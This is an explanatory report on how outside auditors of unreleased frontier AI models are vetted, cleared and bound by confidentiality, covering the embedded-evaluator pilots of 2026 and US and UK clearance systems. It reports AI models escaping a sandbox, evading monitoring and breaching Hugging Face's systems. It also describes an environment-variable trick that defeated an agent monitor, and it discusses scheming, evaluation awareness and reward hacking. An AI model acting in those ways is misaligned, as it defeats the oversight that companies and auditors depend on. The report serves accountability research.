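# Vetting, security clearance and confidentiality rules for outside auditors of frontier AI models

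## Who audits unreleased AI models from outside, and why are they asked to keep secrets?

An external auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or checks its claims about their safety. Companies also call them "third-party assessors" or "evaluators". Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable of their day, and much of it concerns models that are not public. These include finished models that the developer has not released and checkpoints, which are saved snapshots of a model still in training. In 2026 a few auditors began to work inside the developers for days or months at a time, on company premises or systems. They are usually called embedded evaluators.

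Only a few organisations audit unreleased models from outside. METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and did the first embedded work. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they never intended. The research lab Transluce builds tools for examining models, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture has recently joined the field. Two government bodies do similar testing: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers mostly invite these auditors voluntarily, though they are starting to face legal pressure to do so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified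 outsiders evaluate their models, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside auditors bring independent methods and expertise that a developer may lack, especially in classified subjects, though the developer's own staff know the model better. Auditors can also examine safety information that a developer keeps private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Auditors can see this material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. Apollo Research similarly argued in July 2026 that a third party can inspect sensitive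 internals and report only the conclusion. This arrangement requires secrecy, so readers have to take more on trust. The more evidence is withheld, the more that trust depends on who the auditor is and how freely the auditor could speak.

### What auditors can see, and what could leak

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how deeply auditors can access the model, how much information they get about it, and how long they have. Time matters because hurried auditors find only obvious problems. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside testers of Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

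AL1 is black-box access, meaning the auditor can send prompts and read the answers but cannot see the computation in between. The auditor also gets things that customers never do: training checkpoints, the model's raw reasoning, a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn off the classifiers that block dangerous prompts and outputs. The model stays on the company's servers, so an auditor at this level cannot take a copy. But the auditor knows that an unreleased model exists and roughly what it can do, which a competitor could use to infer release plans. Transcripts are also a risk, since a model with its classifiers off may have explained something dangerous about a pathogen. A malicious auditor could even use the helpful-only version for a cyberattack.

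AL2 is grey-box access. The auditor can see some of the model's inner workings, fine-tune it (train it further) on chosen data, and read how the classifiers score each prompt. One of the additions is the log-probability, which measures how likely the model was to produce each word. If a model gives a particular harmful answer, in fixed wording, once in 100,000 tries, a black-box auditor needs about 100,000 attempts to see it once and about 10 million to estimate the rate to within 10 per cent. An auditor with log-probabilities can calculate the rate directly by adding up the values for the words in that answer.

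Charnock and colleagues warn that an auditor can also use log-probabilities to infer the model's size and parts of its architecture. Auditors who fine-tune a model learn ways to get round its safety training, and those who stress-test its classifiers learn where they fail. Attackers could use those classifier weaknesses until the company fixes them. OpenAI and Anthropic have shared details of this sort, including documented vulnerabilities, with the UK and US government institutes.

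AL3 is white-box access, which lets auditors see all of the model's internal computations, retrain it towards any objective and access the classifiers directly. They also receive company documents, including full internal test reports, accounts of how staff chose and filtered the training data, and the rules on which employees may use which systems. Auditors want this access because some faults, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), are very hard to find from the model's answers alone. The risk is also greatest at this level because it extends to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Apollo Research, which wants such access, accepted in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that companies had good reason to fear that an outsider might steal or publish the weights.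 Even an auditor who never receives the weights might reconstruct parts of them from the internal computations.

Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the companies. They base both views largely on how other industries handle inspectors, because AI auditors had little track record. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. By November OpenAI had signed up Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, to analyse OpenAI's models from the inside.

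Auditors also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of a held-out test set, which contains questions the developer has never seen. If the developer gets the questions, they may be used in training, and a good score then proves little.

### Why access is deepening

Until recently, outside testers usually got the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that this is too late. A company uses its models internally well before it sells them, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that period, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers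 every running copy of a model and what staff do when an alarm goes off. A tester who has only the model cannot examine these.

Apollo's remaining objection concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A deceptive model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. Apollo Research (2026) had argued in May that good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence, and that auditors need white-box access to examine what produces it.

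Apollo's main example was an incident in July 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI models exploited a weakness in their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them), evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Testing the finished product could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. It is less clear whether on-site evaluators would have caught it, and Apollo had an interest in the answer because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

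The best evidence comes from two short visits that Charnock and colleagues describe in their paper on embedded assessments. The visits suggest that working on site helps auditors if the company gives them access to the right systems. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In one case, changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that monitoring became much less likely. METR judged the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had less success when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not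 query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Security is another argument for letting auditors work on site. Remote testing often means sending login credentials over the internet to an organisation whose network may be less secure than the developer's. On site, the company can supply the laptop, escort the visitor and keep sensitive files in one room. However, an embedded evaluator picks up things that nobody meant to share. Charnock and colleagues mention overheard conversations and tacit knowledge, such as how a company's engineers improve agents' performance. A contract can list documents much more easily than what a person learns by working among the company's staff for four months.

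### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei argued that nobody could verify a promise to slow down without such people. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

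Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft voiced general support. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories welcomed these statements and one by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and tried to turn them into specific commitments. They wanted narrow non-disclosure agreements and public findings, which companies could redact only to protect specific interests and only within a time limit.

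They also had to define "employee-level" access, because employees differ a great deal in what they can see. The letter defined it as the access given to highly privileged staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues would also accept the access given to senior alignment researchers.

The companies then moved at different speeds. On 22 September OpenAI said that outside groups would assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's agreement covered six people for four months, under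 what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described as scoped rules of access.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but judged that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. OpenAI said the pilot fulfilled a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had pledged to work with independent outside auditors.

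### Three safeguards that are easy to confuse

Outside auditors who have the same access as employees can do the same damage, and part of their job is to publish. Companies respond with three kinds of protection, and people often call all three "security".

Vetting is any check of a person's identity, background, loyalties or interests that is used to decide whether they get access. A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after vetting, that a person may see classified information.

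Confidentiality rules govern what an auditor may say. The basic tool is the non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids sharing specified information. Many developers add publication review, the right to read an auditor's report before it appears and sometimes to approve it. They may also ask for redactions, the removal of particular passages. Some auditors bargain for the right to publish a statement of their working conditions, saying what access they had and what the company refused or cut. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency".

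Technical security limits what an auditor can access and take away, whatever their intentions. It includes company-owned laptops, logs of every session, and permissions based on need to know, so that even a trusted person sees only what the work requires.

The flaw that METR found at Anthropic shows why a company needs secure devices, a duty of confidentiality and vetting. Until engineers have repaired a flaw like that, locked-down laptops can't keep it secret, because it fits in one sentence that an auditor can remember. Only a duty of confidentiality covers that risk, but it does little to stop someone who took the job to steal, or who expects to be working for a competitor before any court hears the case. The company needs vetting to keep that person out. Even an honest auditor with a strict contract can expose the secret if a thief gets into the personal computer that holds their notes.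 Stolen credentials are one of the most common ways into an organisation's systems, and leaked keys can keep working for months.

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how the middle safeguard can break down even among insiders. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported on 1 October that the company had fired the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that they also accused the company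 of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI had hired all three and given them their access, but the two sides disagree about what they were free to tell an auditor.

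## What do AI companies require of outside auditors today?

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with the organisations that test its models before release. The excerpts date from when auditors tested models from their own offices, before the embedded work of 2026. OpenAI calls them illustrative. They seem to come from more than one document, because the auditor is a "Supplier" in some clauses and a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in another. A clause that binds one auditor may therefore be missing from another's contract.

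### What an auditor must keep secret

OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes anything about the company's business, finances, products, customers, suppliers, technology or research that the auditor receives or gains access to during the work. The duty of confidentiality therefore covers even information that OpenAI did not mean to share.

The definition also covers the terms of the contract and the auditor's own work product, meaning the test results, analysis and other material produced under the contract. An auditor who has signed this clause therefore needs OpenAI's permission even to tell readers which restrictions it accepted.

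A separate clause on research publications adds OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work product the auditor created by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the auditor's proposed publication date. For example, if an auditor tests a model in June, OpenAI releases it in August, and the auditor proposes to publish in September, the model no longer counts as non-public.

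But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots", some of which are never released to the public, such as helpful-only versions and checkpoints from halfway through training. On a plain reading, results from those versions stay confidential after the finished model launches unless OpenAI agrees to release them. These results are often the most informative about what a model can do. OpenAI does let auditors publish. It lists three reports that were published after its review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on the earlier model o1, and one on GPT-5 by the security company Irregular.

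The contracts make the usual confidentiality exceptions for information that is already public through no fault of the auditor, that the auditor already had, or that it received from someone entitled to share it. One excerpt also exempts anything the auditor's organisation developed independently, provided the people who developed it had no access to OpenAI's secrets. A small nonprofit would find it much harder than a large accounting firm to keep those people separate from the staff who see the secrets.

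The auditor must also use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI. This matters because the field is small. METR, for example, has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. If its staff learned from OpenAI's documents how to spot a certain kind of deception, this wording would appear to stop them from using that knowledge at Anthropic.

### Approval, expiry and court orders

Under OpenAI's contracts, an auditor may use its work for non-commercial research, academic publication and teaching. In some contracts the auditor keeps that right, and in others OpenAI licenses the work back to it. The auditor must not disclose confidential information without prior written permission, and must submit the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing" before any publication or disclosure.

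The approval requirement is the strictest part of the excerpts because it applies even to a report that contains no secrets. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer, rule out no grounds for refusal, and provide no appeal. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy, but an auditor has to trust it to review them only for those purposes.

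Another, less restrictive excerpt exempts non-commercial research on generally available versions of OpenAI's technology from the duty of confidentiality, even if OpenAI has not approved the publication. An auditor under these terms can test the public product and publish the results, much as any other customer could.

Under the same excerpt, the auditor's duty of confidence ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, but the auditor must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods and model architectures easily fit that description and could stay secret for many years. Ordinary test scores are more likely to lose protection after two years, but by then the developer will probably have replaced the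 model.

The auditor may also disclose information when a law or court order requires it. It must first try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's restriction on who may see the material), and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception does not cover an auditor that alerts a regulator on its own initiative.

Developers have a practical reason to want such a clause. Charnock and colleagues point out that a court may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes, incident reports or unredacted assessments once a company has shared them with an outsider. A company that fears this may decide not to share them.

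### What auditors get in return

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models it intends to release. It provides more sensitive access, such as helpful-only models, when an assessment needs it and under stricter security. It also agrees not to retain the auditor's data where necessary, which helps keep test questions secret.

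The excerpts require the auditing organisation to have procedures against leaks, but they let it choose its own staff and do not require background checks on individuals. This was reasonable when the model stayed on OpenAI's servers and the auditors worked from their own offices.

Some of OpenAI's outside experts have little of their own to publish. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI ran its own tests of what a malicious user could do by retraining the model, and asked outside assessors to criticise the method over several weeks. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. In other projects, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys, and OpenAI describes the exercise in its system cards, which report on a model's testing. The public learns about this work mainly from OpenAI.

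### The industry's shared position

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) described its member companies' practices three months before OpenAI published its excerpts. It did not prescribe those practices, since no standards existed. Members differed in what they wanted from outside assessments and how they ran them.

The forum distinguishes three purposes for outside audits: checking the developer's own tests, applying different methods to the same safety claims, and supplying expertise and extra capacity that the developer lacks. How much confidential material an auditor needs depends on the purpose. To repeat a developer's test, an auditor may need a nearly identical version of the model along with the exact prompts and scoring rules. An auditor running its own test may need only the model.

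The forum acknowledges that exact replication may be impossible if the developer's techniques depend on sensitive intellectual property, or on infrastructure that it can't share securely. Companies can then refuse the closest check on their results to preserve secrecy. The forum's members also choose when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes, based on the risk and the assessor's qualifications. The forum treats outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, and its report doesn't cover assessments of compliance with regulations.

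### The four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI had softened its position on publication by September 2026. The company published seven principles under which developers get time to fix problems before a report appears and may request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A right to request redactions is narrower than a right to approve the whole report, because the company has to object to particular passages.

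The principles also define a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model's safety that evidence can test. A developer should state the risks and conditions the claim covers, along with its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants outsiders to check whether the evidence supports these cases and whether staff followed the conditions in them.

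Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published eight days later, also proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims. Apollo warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings did little to influence the company's decisions.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this model. Apollo Research's six evaluators will use their four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

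- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and attacks on the models do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, and monitoring records, as well as conversations with researchers. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

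METR's pilot is narrower. OpenAI intends METR to examine the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a further assessment of the company's monitoring.

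Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November 2026, describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI, and read their raw reasoning. They can also run some tests of their own and read selected company evaluations, safety-case documents and a large number of past transcripts. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

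Goodfire, by contrast, will use its analysis of model internals to help OpenAI monitor, debug and align training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish findings as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it's weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than the other three pilots.

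### Who gets in, and whom they may talk to

The pilots introduce checks on individual staff. Transluce reports that OpenAI must review and approve each embedded staff member beforehand, and can screen them for security and confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. OpenAI's protocols for all four organisations include a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which a person may not move between an auditor and a company it audits.

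To address the risk of leaks when evaluators work on site, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision, physical separation from unrelated work, limits on what evaluators take off site, and cooling-off periods. However, a company that approves each evaluator gains some power over who judges it.

Transluce declined payment for itself and its staff, and OpenAI covers only the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. The pilot therefore avoids one obvious conflict of interest, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access.

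OpenAI also controls conversations with its employees. NPR reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must bring the company in before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But under this rule, an unapproved employee can't raise a problem with Apollo without the company learning of it.

Apollo says, in a summary that Mowshowitz quotes, that it can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

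If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for proof in the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it and the logs were outside the agreed scope, Apollo could publish that it had sought an attestation and not received one, but it could not publish the engineer's account as a finding.

The rule has a sensible basis, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. The drawback is greatest where staff know something that nobody wrote down. Charnock and colleagues value access to staff because employees' accounts can show where actual practice differs from written procedures. They also acknowledge the risk to companies that staff may reveal unrelated secrets by accident, or concerns they have not yet raised with management.

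### What the embedded auditors may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The second category is wide, because embedded evaluators see non-public information as part of their work. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. It will also list what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and what difference this made.

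Apollo has similar terms, which explicitly bar OpenAI from requesting redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These rights are a clear improvement on the 2025 wording that made the contract's terms confidential. The limit on redactions will still be hard to enforce, since an embarrassing passage may also contain real secrets.

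Transluce accepted a stricter condition for models that exist only inside OpenAI. It may test at least one of them but can't publish any results about it. This weakens the main argument for embedding auditors, which is that models can be dangerous before their release. The public will learn only about released models, and OpenAI alone decides which models to release.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings about unreleased models to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access, redactions or other conditions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company, then can escalate it to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can also approach the committee directly.

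This lets Transluce bypass a manager who wants to hide a problem. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and the route goes no further. Charnock and colleagues recommend that, as embedded assessments mature, evaluators also be able to take particularly serious, unresolved concerns to a government body.

Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Reports in a common format would let readers compare auditors' working conditions, which was hard when each contract was secret.

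### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has promised auditors employee-like access and editorial freedom, which go further than OpenAI's terms. Amodei also pledged desks in Anthropic's offices and company laptops, according to Charnock and colleagues. The access is to be ongoing, whereas OpenAI's agreement with Apollo runs for four months and its agreement with Transluce for six weeks.

An evaluator can have final say over its conclusions and still have to keep unfixed vulnerabilities or training methods confidential. How much a reader learns therefore depends on what the company and METR decide to keep confidential in each report.

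METR's earlier visit to Anthropic, in March, was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may invite auditors for such visits when it expects good news and hold back when scrutiny is most needed. Ongoing access largely removes that choice, as long as the company can't easily end it.

Google DeepMind has made a looser commitment than Anthropic and OpenAI. Its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate". Anthropic's and OpenAI's written policies contain similar qualifications, but both companies have since added to their commitments.

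Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire from METR about model capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. Their answers included information missing from public documents. A questionnaire is less intrusive than an on-site audit and requires little vetting because nobody enters the company's offices, but the auditor depends on the company's own answers.

### Do the pilots meet Altman's pledge?

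Transluce acknowledges that its pilot is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. OpenAI's announcement offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to fit each evaluation. Mowshowitz argues that the programme looks like a retreat from Altman's pledge because the announcement doesn't mention it, though he hopes the pilots will lead to something fuller.

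Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as an employee and are not simply "hired to do a specific job".

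OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Charnock and colleagues give two reasons to be careful with internal messaging such as Slack. It mixes safety discussions with personal information and unrelated commercial strategy, and employees who know outsiders are reading may move sensitive conversations elsewhere. They still include messaging channels among the sources that developers could open. They recommend that a developer refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it should share with the evaluator, whereas Transluce's terms leave the decision to OpenAI.

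Much of the disagreement is about who chooses the questions. OpenAI's terms suit an auditor who knows at the start which claim to test and which records are relevant. An employee on a risk team who notices something odd in a neighbouring system can message a colleague and look into it, while an embedded evaluator may first need a wider scope and approval to talk to that colleague. The need-to-know rule limits the damage one untrustworthy evaluator can do, but it also makes unexpected problems harder to find. METR's agreement partly solves this by letting METR set its own priorities, though only within one training run.

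Vague words such as "selected" and "relevant" soon led to a dispute. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during talks.

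Chen's word "initial" may mean that OpenAI planned to start narrowly and expand later. But if Apollo's scope stayed as Meinke described it, most of the assessment would be impossible. Evidence from part of one model's training can't establish whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, and it is little help in judging whether OpenAI would detect such attempts. Nightingale similarly judged in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims in Apollo's assignment and less than OpenAI had announced. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

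OpenAI benefits from a reputation for openness and Apollo from wider access, so both have an interest in how the public sees the dispute. Von Arx's comments and the memo come from the same group, so they aren't independent of each other. The talks were still going on as of 5 December. The public knows about the disagreement because Apollo was free to describe it.

The table compares the published terms. OpenAI's common protocols also apply to METR and Goodfire. A dash marks a point that the terms described above do not settle.

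| Agreement | Vetting | Secrecy | Publication | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI contract excerpts, 2025 | No checks on individuals in the excerpts | Covers OpenAI's information, the auditor's work and the contract terms; one excerpt sets a two-year limit, except for trade secrets | OpenAI approves in writing; one excerpt exempts non-commercial research on public versions | No route in the excerpts |
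| OpenAI protocols for all four pilots, 2026 | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | Secure on-site environment; attestation for employee discussions | After redaction of confidential information | Protocol for oversight and dispute resolution |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | As in the common protocols | Pre-approved employee contacts; no publishing of their statements without attestation or independent proof | Two reports; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may disclose a refused attestation and the effect of redactions |
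| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI approves and screens each embedded person | No public results on internal-only models | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's safety committee, which also gets the unredacted findings |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, 2026 | — | Company laptops and offices; some material stays private | No editorial control by Anthropic | — |

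## What would a government security clearance add?

OpenAI screens Transluce's embedded staff itself. The US government vets people much more thoroughly before trusting them with secrets, and several proposals would bring parts of its system to AI companies. A clearance investigation would uncover things about an auditor's finances and foreign ties that a company would struggle to find out, and the clearance would let the auditor use classified knowledge in tests. But it would not create a legal duty to keep the company's secrets.

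### How a person gets a US clearance

US clearances have three levels, based on how much an unauthorised disclosure could harm national security. A disclosure could cause damage at the Confidential level, "serious" damage at Secret and "exceptionally grave" damage at Top Secret. Some Top Secret holders also get access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which agencies keep in separate compartments.

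Nobody can apply for a security clearance on their own behalf. A government agency or a contractor with its own clearance must sponsor the person for a job that needs access to classified information, as *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains. Only the employing organisation can determine whether a job needs that access, according to the *FAQS* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out more than 95 per cent of federal background investigations. METR therefore could not get a clearance for an evaluator just because Anthropic would find it reassuring.

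The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. A false or missing answer can itself lead to refusal. The sponsoring agency checks the answers against credit, citizenship and police databases, and sometimes grants an interim clearance at this point. Next, an investigator verifies the answers, searches records and, if the clearance level requires it, interviews the applicant and people who know them. Some agencies add a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination.

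An adjudicator, a trained official at the sponsoring agency, reads the file and decides whether the person is eligible. Before an eligible person can see a particular document, the agency must also grant the clearance and confirm that the person needs to know the information.

### What adjudicators weigh

Adjudicators across the government apply the same 13 guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

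The adjudicator considers the whole person, including how serious and recent any misconduct was and whether someone could use it for blackmail. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. *The Origins of SEAD 4*, an account of the guidelines by the law firm Tully Legal, notes that once an official raises a concern, the applicant has to dispel it. The table shows the five guidelines that matter most for people who might handle AI secrets.

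| Guideline | What can count against a person | What can ease the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Relatives, associates or investments abroad that expose the person to pressure | Foreign ties are slight, or loyalties in the US are deep and long-standing |
| Finances | Debts, gambling losses, or wealth that legal income does not explain | The debt came from illness, divorce or job loss, and the person is dealing with it |
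| Protected information | Leaking it, storing it in the wrong place, or looking at files without a need to know | The breach was an accident that the person reported promptly, or training was poor |
| Outside activities | Work for a foreign organisation, or for any body that publishes on defence or protected technology | A security office finds no conflict, or the person stops |
| Information technology | Breaking into systems, or copying protected data to unauthorised devices | The misuse was minor or unintentional, and the person corrected it |

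The guideline on outside activities is awkward to apply to auditors, because publishing about sensitive technology is part of their job. A cleared government contractor who also worked part-time for a nonprofit evaluator might have to show a security office that the two roles did not conflict.

Officials keep checking people after granting clearances. They used to repeat the investigation every five to ten years, but DCSA replaced nearly all repeat investigations with continuous vetting at the end of June 2026. Automated systems regularly check data on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime and credit, as well as public records and agency-specific information. Clearance holders must also report certain changes in their own lives and worrying behaviour by colleagues. DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026) requires contractors' staff to update the questionnaire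 every five years.

The government is still rebuilding its clearance system. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which leads the reform, rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" because delays to improvements in continuous vetting had limited its effectiveness. An AI company that relied on a clearance would also be relying on continuous vetting.

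### Clearing the organisation, and the British system

A cleared person still can't read a Secret document in an ordinary office. A company whose staff will hold classified material needs its own facility clearance. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company for specific work, and the government then clears its senior managers and checks whether foreigners own or influence it. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, puts DCSA's rejection rate in March 2023 at 53 per cent for sponsorship packages and 70 per cent for initial facility clearance packages. A small nonprofit new to the process would probably struggle with the paperwork.

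Clearing a facility does not mean vetting everyone in the company. INSA (2026), an industry association for intelligence contractors, warns that many support staff in IT, finance and administration are not covered by federal vetting even though they have privileged access to corporate networks. Even if every auditor were cleared, an unvetted systems administrator at an AI company could still have access to its weights.

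The UK also requires an employer to sponsor the applicant. Security Check (SC) is the usual clearance for regular access to SECRET material, and involves checks of criminal, credit and Security Service (MI5) records. Developed Vetting (DV), for frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material, adds a detailed interview, conversations with referees and a closer look at finances. Companies that do classified work also have duties, and the Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) sets standards for how they assess insider threats, screen staff before vetting and monitor them afterwards.

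### What happens to someone who leaks

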